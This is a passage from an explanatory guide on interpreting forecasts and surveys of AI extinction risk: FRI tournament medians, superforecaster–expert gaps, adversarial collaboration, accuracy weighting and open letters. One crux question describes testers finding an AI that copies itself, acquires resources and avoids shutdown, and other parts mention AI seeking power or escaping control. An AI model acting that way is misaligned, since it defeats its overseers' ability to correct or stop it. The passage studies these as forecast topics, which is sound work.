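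The ratio for 2030 is the least reliable number in the table. It depends on whether the median superforecaster meant one in a million or one in a hundred thousand, and people have little practice in telling such probabilities apart. In FRI's experiment, switching between percentages and odds shifted college graduates' answers by far more than this factor of ten. If the superforecasters' median had been 0.001%, the ratio would have been 20 instead of 200, but the difference would still have been about 0.02 percentage points.

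The groups also disagreed about timing. If we treat each group's medians for the three dates as one person's beliefs, the AI experts placed 37% of this century's extinction risk before 2050, and the superforecasters placed 8%. For 2050 to 2100, the medians imply a risk of 1.9 percentage points for the experts and 0.35 for the superforecasters, a ratio of about five.

We can split the gap for 2100 in a similar way. Extinction by AI is also a catastrophe, so the chance of extinction equals the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. Dividing the medians puts that last chance at 18% for superforecasters (0.38 / 2.13) and 25% for experts (3 / 12). The ratio of 8 between the groups' extinction forecasts is therefore the product of a ratio of 5.6 for whether AI kills a tenth of humanity and 1.4 for whether it goes on to kill nearly everyone. These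 figures are rough, because medians don't have to multiply in this way, but they suggest that most of the disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would happen.

That is a little surprising, because many of the sceptical arguments in the team write-ups concerned the last step. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that an AI might have many methods, including engineered diseases and technologies nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

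The gap also looks smaller beside the spread within each group. Most of the AI experts' answers for 2100 ranged from one in a thousand to near certainty, so roughly a quarter of those experts were probably less worried than the median superforecaster. "Experts think the risk is eight times higher" would misdescribe that quarter. A more accurate summary is "The median AI expert gave 3%, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and both groups varied widely."

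The two groups had broadly similar priorities despite the eightfold gap in their probabilities, and a report that gives only the probabilities leaves this out. After the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. When FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the experts again gave the most to AI, while the superforecasters put it second, after nuclear war. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have seen AI as underfunded at the time, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely.

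### Eight weeks of argument

One objection to the tournament is that the two sides never properly engaged with each other's arguments. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Some participants have since said that they were running out of energy by the time the groups merged, and that comment threads were a poor place to change anyone's mind.

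FRI tested this objection in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI recruited 11 AI-risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, and 11 concerned participants, all domain experts. It found the concerned participants through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

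The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Little of the concerned group's five-point fall was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

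The final ratio of about 170 reflects how FRI chose the participants, so it would be misleading to quote it as the gap between experts and superforecasters in general. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement well. Spending 1,000 hours instead of 80 might have resolved it, though Karger says he has seen no evidence for that.

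### Why new evidence would not settle it soon

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. FRI wanted questions whose answers would be known by 2030, so that the two sides could learn who was right about something before it was too late. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

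Karger's account of the sceptics' answers shows why the effect is so small. They would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR reported such abilities, a tenfold increase, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of this. To be consistent, they must expect to be at about 0.09% if METR finds nothing, so the most likely outcome would hardly affect them. The following table combines these figures with an imaginary concerned participant, who gives the finding a 30% chance:

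| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 200 |
| Testers find the abilities | 27% | 1% | 26 | 27 |
| Testers do not find them | 17% | 0.09% | 16.9 | about 190 |

If the testers find the abilities, both people become more worried. The gap between their probabilities widens by six percentage points, but the ratio falls from 200 to 27. Anyone who reports that two groups are converging therefore needs to say whether they are measuring the difference in percentage points or the ratio.

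The groups also differed in which questions were most informative to them. The concerned participants would have learned most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics would have learned most from new lethal technologies and from real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, since theoretical arguments did not persuade them. Commonly debated topics such as the near-term economic effects of AI mattered little to either group. One of the better predictors of whether someone would change her mind was whether her peers did. This could mean that people follow their peers, or that they trust their peers to notice new evidence.

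The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider group of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned.

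Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. Participants' forecasts of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future support this, with a median of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. But the thousand-year question added milder outcomes as well as extending the deadline, so we can't tell from the 30% and 40% how much of the agreement comes from the extra time. If the sceptics' risk of 0.12% by 2100 continued at the same rate for a thousand years, it would reach only about 1.6%. The rest of their 30% must come from the milder outcomes, from an expectation that the danger will grow, or from both. A headline such as "sceptics accept a 30% risk of doom" would be wrong, because the 30% includes outcomes in which people are alive but miserable.

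Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed in assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Either outlook could be a sensible place to start, and a single experiment or news event is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

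The sceptics did not find their numbers reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Reporters who call such forecasters "unworried" are describing the size of the estimate rather than what the forecasters think about it.

### Knowledge and self-selection

AI experts' greater knowledge of AI may explain part of the gap, but it probably isn't the main cause. In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. In the tournament, 44% of all the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. But if ignorance had been the main cause, the superforecasters should have moved towards the experts as they learned, and Karger and colleagues found no material movement after four months. The sceptics in the 2023 project also barely changed their forecasts,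 although they put in more than twice as many hours as their opponents.

The gap also appears outside AI. The tournament's nuclear specialists put the probability of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The ratio is about 7.4, nearly the same as for AI, even though nuclear weapons technology is eighty years old and nobody expects a breakthrough. Participants who worried about one risk also tended to worry about others. An explanation that depends on special features of AI, such as its rapid progress, therefore can't account for the whole pattern.

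A second possible explanation is self-selection, as with the guests at the Summit on Existential Security. People who worry about catastrophic risks are more likely to become experts on them and to join a summer-long forecasting tournament about them. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have cared unusually about the subject. FRI warned that the experts who signed up might not represent their fields.

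Self-selection probably raised the experts' median, but that doesn't prove the experts wrong, because people who have found good evidence of a danger will also choose to work on it. Broader samples also suggest that selection for worry doesn't fully explain the gap. Published researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose invitation didn't mention risk, gave a median of 5%. Their question also covered severe disempowerment and had no deadline, so the figure doesn't confirm the tournament experts' 3%, but it does suggest that ordinary AI researchers' estimates are not close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

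A third explanation is that superforecasters doubted that powerful AI would arrive soon. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI systems would be able to replace human labour fully, or transform the economy to a similar degree, by 2070. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that such systems, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), would exist by then:

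| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The first row differs from the headline medians because it includes only people who answered the later survey. The superforecasters' estimate rose more than fourfold when they assumed AGI would arrive, but the experts' estimate rose too, so the ratio fell only from 9 to 6. Extending the forecast period by a century reduced it further, to 2.3. The superforecasters' doubts about the arrival of AGI therefore seem to explain a small part of the gap, and their belief that its dangers would take longer to appear seems to explain more. The later questions didn't require AI to be the cause of extinction, which may have inflated those answers a little.

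### What a forecasting record can show

Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting accurately, but their skill may not carry over to questions about AI extinction. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, they built their reputation in a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015. Most questions concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasting AI extinction by 2100 means looking decades further ahead, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is far below 10%. They may not be able to distinguish one in 300 from one in 30 as well as they distinguish 60% from 70%.

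Three years later, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts on those questions with the outcomes, the first direct test of the participants. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

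On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off. The figures are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
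| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

By Bayes' rule, each outcome favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by the ratio in the last column. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1. They aren't, because all four reflect language models improving faster than expected. The combined ratio is therefore higher than that of a single row but much lower than 65 to 1. The outcomes also concern only the speed of AI progress, and someone who correctly predicts how well a model does mathematics can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

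Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. They expected carbon-capture plants to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Their success on AI could therefore reflect a general faith in new technology as well as knowledge of AI.

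FRI also checked whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This removes the strongest argument for preferring either side, but it is only weak evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated. A few dozen questions measure skill imprecisely, which shrinks the observed correlation. The expected observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the measurement's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences. If the true correlation were 0.3 and only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected skill, the expected observed correlation would be 0.15, which a study of this size could easily fail to detect.

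### Weighting people by their accuracy

An analyst who wants one number from the two groups can give each a weight. If *w* is the weight on the superforecasters, *s* their estimate and *e* the experts' estimate, then

pooled estimate = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *e*

An equally weighted average of the superforecasters' and experts' median probabilities of AI extinction by 2100 is 1.7%. Putting 80% of the weight on superforecasters gives 0.9%, and putting 80% on experts gives 2.5%. Because the choice of weights can nearly triple the result, an analyst who publishes a pooled figure should explain how they chose the weights.

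Weighting forecasts by past accuracy makes sense where forecasters get quick feedback on similar questions. Here, the result depends on which record an analyst uses, and any of three could be described as "weighted by accuracy". Accuracy on all the resolved questions gives no reason to favour either group. Accuracy on the AI questions favours the experts and would raise the estimate. Skill at predicting other participants' answers, which FRI's reciprocal scores measured, would lower it sharply. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the best fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts.

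The reciprocal scores are also less impressive than they look. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may already have known one another's views. The scoring may also be biased, since most people expect others to think somewhat as they do. A participant who privately believes the probability is 40% is then likely to overestimate everyone else's answers and lose points, even if 40% turns out to be reasonable.

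Combining forecasts seems to improve accuracy more than choosing between forecasters. On the resolved questions, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference between the best and worst groups. These were short-term questions, but the result suggests that including both groups may matter more than deciding which deserves more weight.

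AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments should not rely on any of these numbers, because no validated model or method lies behind them. One of its two writers advises FRI's expert panel and values that work, so the objection is only to forecasts of existential risk. The lack of a validated method is a good reason not to treat 0.38% or 3% as a measurement, but a weaker reason not to publish them, since officials who ignore every estimate will still act on some view of the risk, and a stated figure is easier to challenge. The sensible course for a reporter is to print both medians without pooling them, and to say that neither group has shown that it can forecast such an event.

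More evidence will arrive when the next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91.

### The comparison in 2026

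The tournament's figures date from before the release of ChatGPT, but many articles still quote them in the present tense. FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. The panel defined a catastrophe in nearly the same way as the 2022 tournament.

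The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also cites the estimates that experts gave in that round without a scenario, which were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% and 5%. These are different people, so it would be wrong to report that experts have become less worried. The panel recruits leading scientists and people from industry and policy research, while the tournament drew many of its experts from effective altruism. The lower figure for 2050 fits the idea that self-selection raised the tournament's estimates, but a change in opinion could also explain it.

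Experts and superforecasters now hold similar views on several nearer-term questions. In a 2026 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. If such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters both saw a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from 2026, found that the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, if it arrives this century. Superforecasters no longer appear to expect slower progress than experts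 do.

None of this shows that the gap over catastrophe has closed. The threshold is 50 deaths for the smaller event and more than 800 million for the larger one, so a forecaster could give 70% to the first and far below 1% to the second without contradiction. In 2022 and 2023, the groups often agreed about the near future and still disagreed about extinction. FRI's published summary of the ninth round gives the experts' medians for catastrophe, but not the superforecasters' figures or the spread within either group. It is therefore an open question whether the old gap persists and how large it is, and it would be a guess to write that "experts remain far more worried than superforecasters".

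AI systems now form a third group of forecasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the language model forecasts on FRI's new risk dashboard give an AI catastrophe a probability below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, which is compatible with the panel experts' medians. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how far this success carries over to other kinds. The same uncertainty applied to superforecasters in 2022. The models' agreement with human experts does little to resolve it, because the models were trained on text that includes those experts' estimates.

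Until FRI publishes comparable figures for both groups, a reporter can describe the gap accurately by including the year: "In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert saw a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster saw a 2% chance." A second sentence could add that the two groups have since given similar answers about smaller AI disasters, and that their record so far doesn't show which group to believe about the larger one.

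## What experts can be said to agree on

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but both groups gave AI the largest share of extra money and research time. "Experts agree" therefore means little unless the writer says what they agree on. In debates about AI risk, the phrase usually stands for one of four claims.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
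|---|---|---|
| A probability | "Experts put the risk at 10%" | Answers to one question that lie close together, not only a median |
| A threshold | "Most experts put the risk at 1% or more" | The share of the group at or above a line that the writer chose beforehand |
| Attention | "Experts agree that the risk deserves more research" | A direct question about priority, preferably compared with other uses of the same money or time |
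| A policy | "Experts want to slow AI down" | A question that names the measure, who would carry it out and what the alternatives are |

All four also need a group of known size, chosen in a known way.

Evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to the others. Someone who simply compares costs and benefits will support a safety measure if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is her probability of disaster, *r* is the share of that probability the measure would remove, *L* is the loss from a disaster and *C* is the cost of the measure. An expert who says 2% and thinks the measure would halve the risk expects it to remove one percentage point. So does an expert who says 20% and thinks it would remove a twentieth. If they agree about *L* and *C*, they will agree about the policy, although their probabilities differ tenfold. Two experts who both say 10% can disagree about the same measure if one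 of them thinks it would only hand the lead to a less careful developer.

Experts don't agree on a probability. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar division when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, caused by advanced AI before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make any estimate.

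Even a careful paper can make a divided group look united. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but 3% was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters, who made up about half of the participants, had a median of 0.38%.

A claim that most experts put the risk at or above some threshold has better support when the threshold is low. The lower quartile of the researchers' answers in December 2024 was 1%, so at least three-quarters gave 1% or more. Non-response could have inflated that share, but by Christiano's formula the true share would still be 67% if researchers who held this view were one and a half times as likely to answer as the others, and it would fall to half only if they were three times as likely. It is therefore fairly safe to write that "most published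 AI researchers put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or more", but not to write the same of 10%, since only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more.

### The claim that the field expects disaster

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) printed his post in an article about nine experts with similar warnings. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he is a good witness to what his colleagues told him. But he didn't say how many of them think this, and "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 90% chance. The article shows that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how common the worry is, because it covers only people who gave warnings.

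In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI puts the "median view" among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts at roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if development continues. The figure is correct, but the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are severely disempowered. "Median view" also suggests that the researchers share an opinion, although up to half of them gave a lower figure.

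In ordinary English, someone who expects a disaster thinks it is more likely than not. Portfolio.hu reports that 26% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 25%, so at most about a quarter of them could have given more than 50%. The true share is probably much smaller, since only about 5% gave 70% or more in the 2023 survey. A reporter could accurately write that a minority of AI researchers expect a disaster and that many more think one is likely enough to worry about.

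### The claim that serious researchers dismiss it

The opposite claim, that researchers dismiss existential risk, often rests on the University College London survey in which 3.4% of researchers named it when asked what worried them most. Responsible AI UK reported in a headline that researchers do not seem to be concerned about the existential threat. This doesn't follow, because no single worry was common. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, and bias and privacy, which researchers have studied for years, reached only 4.5% and 4.0%. The same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that researchers dismiss privacy as well.

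The categories were also narrow. Researchers who wrote about "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately from those who wrote about existential risk. Together the four categories cover up to 10.4% of the answers, about as many as malicious use. The true figure may be lower, because one answer could fall into several categories. (The percentages in the full list add up to about 137%.)

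A claim that researchers dismiss the risk should rest on answers that dismiss it. At least one survey respondent gave such an answer, saying that he worried about how people use AI but not about rogue superintelligence. The researchers who sorted the answers could count any others. Only 1.4% of respondents said that nothing about AI concerned them.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and 16% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". The question concerned other people's worries about every kind of future risk, so a journalist who reported that most AI researchers think fears about AI rest on misunderstanding could make the researchers seem more sceptical about extinction than they are. A researcher may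 think that the public has learned about AI from films and still have her own reasons to put the risk of extinction at 10%.

Some prominent researchers reject the danger. According to TVW, Yann LeCun argues that people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover and that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will shape all the information people receive. Given his view and Hinton's, it is false to say that all experts are worried or that no serious scientist is, but their opinions don't show how many of their colleagues agree with either of them.

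### Two open statements

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that the world should treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. As Kestin and Soares recount, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

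The signatories agreed that the risk deserves attention. The sentence they signed contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who puts the risk at 90% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 0.1%, because a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. A signatory could favour a ban on advanced AI, stricter testing, or just more research.

The statement puts AI on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, but that doesn't imply that the two dangers are equally likely or equally severe. Readers also tend to take this comparison too far. Field, for example, describes leading laboratories and scientists as citing "existential risks comparable to nuclear war".

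We know that hundreds of people signed the statement, but not how many saw it and decided against signing, so we can't calculate the share who signed. People may leave their names off because they disagree with the statement, dislike the organisers, fear their employer's reaction or never received the email. The list of signatures also doesn't distinguish people who signed with conviction from those who signed because a respected colleague had.

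Two polls asked samples of known size about the CAIS sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did, as Kestin and Soares report. If the pollsters had published only the names of those who agreed, the lists would have had about 700 voters and 110 students. Both would have looked like strong support, although most of the students had not agreed. The gap between the polls is hard to explain because they surveyed different people in different years, but each produced a percentage. The original statement lists only the people who signed it, so it can't show what percentage of AI experts agree.

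The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" goes further and proposes a policy. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow the development of the most advanced systems if the risks outpace human oversight. Because the call is conditional, a signatory might want a slowdown at once, or might want the framework as insurance and hope it is never used.

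Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) leaves out of its headline the condition attached to the request, and describes 1,100 signatories as "the people building AI". Nobody knows how many employees considered the letter, so it is unclear whether the signatories speak for most of their colleagues. If 2,000 employees considered it, 55% signed, but if 20,000 did, only 5.5% signed. An accurate headline would give the number of signatures and the request, such as "1,100 AI company staff ask for a way to slow the technology if it outruns control".

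TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* uses the same phrase for separate calls for a slowdown, which a few company heads made in September 2026 after Coxon's resignation. Those executives had their own commercial interests, and a writer who merges their calls with the July letter will give the impression that companies and staff made one joint demand.

Despite these limits, a long list of names on a letter can settle some arguments. The names of over 1,100 insiders are more than enough to refute the claim that only outsiders fear advanced AI or want a means of slowing it.

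### Concern without a shared probability

Surveys find broad agreement on weaker claims. In Field's sample of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, too few to account for the result. Even if all of them agreed, about 75% of the others must have agreed too.

Yet 43% of the same experts said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. People who work in industry leaned towards agreeing with both statements, averaging 3.71 out of 5 for the first and 3.57 for the second. The statements are compatible because "overstated" compares the danger with what other people say about it. An engineer who keeps hearing that the probability is 50% but believes it is 2% can think the danger is overstated and still think researchers should worry about it. Neither statement requires a probability,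 so people with very different estimates can agree with both.

Small changes of wording also matter for claims this weak. Field asked experts whether they agreed that researchers "should be concerned" about catastrophic risks, but his table of results shortens this to "should consider" them. Almost anyone could accept the second version, including someone who had considered the risks and found them negligible. Field also includes in a "broad consensus" the view that some AIs may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, with which 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. Others would call the experts divided on this. Since there is no agreed threshold for a consensus, it is better to report the percentage who agreed than to call the result a consensus.

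IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey on national security in which 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the limit they would each set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. The 61% could include one respondent who thinks the risk is 2% and tolerates 1%, and another who thinks it is 30% and tolerates 20%. The result shows that most respondents found the risk too high, but not how high they thought it was, so it would be wrong to write that "61% of security experts think catastrophe is likely."

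The strongest agreement in the AI Impacts surveys concerns safety research. In December 2024, 72% of researchers wanted society to give it more or much more priority, according to Portfolio.hu. The 2023 questionnaire, as Grace and colleagues reproduce it, defined safety research broadly, as work that aims mainly to reduce the potential risks of AI systems rather than to improve their abilities. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should), and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. A researcher who thinks extinction is impossible could still want more of the last two. The 72% therefore supports "most AI researchers want more work on safety", but not "most AI researchers want more work on preventing extinction".

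Supporting more safety research would also require little sacrifice from most respondents, since few researchers would lose anything if others did more of it, and some would gain funding. Agreement usually shrinks when a question includes what people would have to give up, and a question about slowing AI down comes closer to doing that.

### Faster, slower or the same

In the same survey of December 2024, researchers split almost evenly over how fast AI should progress. Portfolio.hu reports that 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%.

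This fits with the 72% who wanted more safety research, because people can want that at any speed of progress. It also shows that we can infer little about researchers' policy preferences from their probabilities. About 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but only 34% preferred slower progress. If the same kinds of people answered both questions, at least a third of those who gave 10% or more did not prefer slower progress. Some may expect faster progress to cure diseases or help solve the safety problem, and others may think a slowdown is impossible to enforce.

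Respondents chose the rate of global progress that would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future, so even the 34% doesn't quite measure support for a policy. Someone might feel more optimistic if AI advanced slowly but oppose every law that could slow it.

Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey of AI researchers in which four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said that it should. Some of the four in ten may have been content with the current pace, so the headline "40% of researchers want a slowdown" could overstate the result.

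*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This appears to be the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from early October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, about 55% in all, so "stopping" here means a pause. A quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

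| Survey | Question | Share on the cautious side |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Which pace of progress would make you most optimistic? | 34% slower |
| Researchers in Tech Brew's report, April 2025 | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | About 40% no |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | What should happen to the development of the most powerful models? | About 55% slower or paused |

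The rows can't establish the trend they appear to show. The surveys used different questions and different respondents, and only the Cybernews question was specifically about the most powerful models, which people may want to slow down while other AI research continues. Opinion may also have changed, since the Cybernews poll came a month after Coxon's resignation and less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Even if Cybernews had sampled at random, the 55% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way with only 103 respondents, so the true share could be below half.

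People who agree about the danger may also act on it differently. Palisade Research interviewed current and former laboratory staff, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10%, which he calls absurdly high, and stays at the company because he believes his work reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight, as SMARTmania reports.

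### What worries researchers most

Researchers seem to agree more on how to rank the dangers of AI than on how large any of them is. In three surveys with different formats, harm from people's use of AI ranked above a loss of control over AI.

| Survey | What respondents did | Misuse and false information | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| University College London | Wrote down their greatest worry | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8% | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
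| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Rated their concern about each of several scenarios over 30 years | False information 83%, large-scale manipulation of opinion 77% | Powerful AI with badly set goals 46% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Chose the main danger of the next ten years | Malicious use 37.9% | Alignment problems, below 28.2% |

The AI Impacts percentages are far higher because respondents could call every scenario a substantial or extreme concern, while respondents to the other two surveys had to choose among them. That is why 46% of researchers can be seriously concerned about powerful AI with the wrong goals but only 4% name alignment and control as a greatest worry. The order of the dangers is similar in the surveys that produced these two figures, which a headline based on either survey alone would miss.

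*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* partly fits the pattern. Its 272 experts gave the highest expected severity over five years to dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Weapons and false information also rank high on the other lists. Concentration of power came up in only 3.9% of the London answers, but in the Cybernews poll, 28.2% of researchers chose economic and political effects, which included concentration of power, as the main danger, more than chose alignment problems. "Dangerous capabilities" is harder to match to the other lists because it covers both human misuse and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

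The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This clears up disagreements that come from misread definitions. It can also draw people towards the group's view, so they may end up agreeing more than experts answering independently would.

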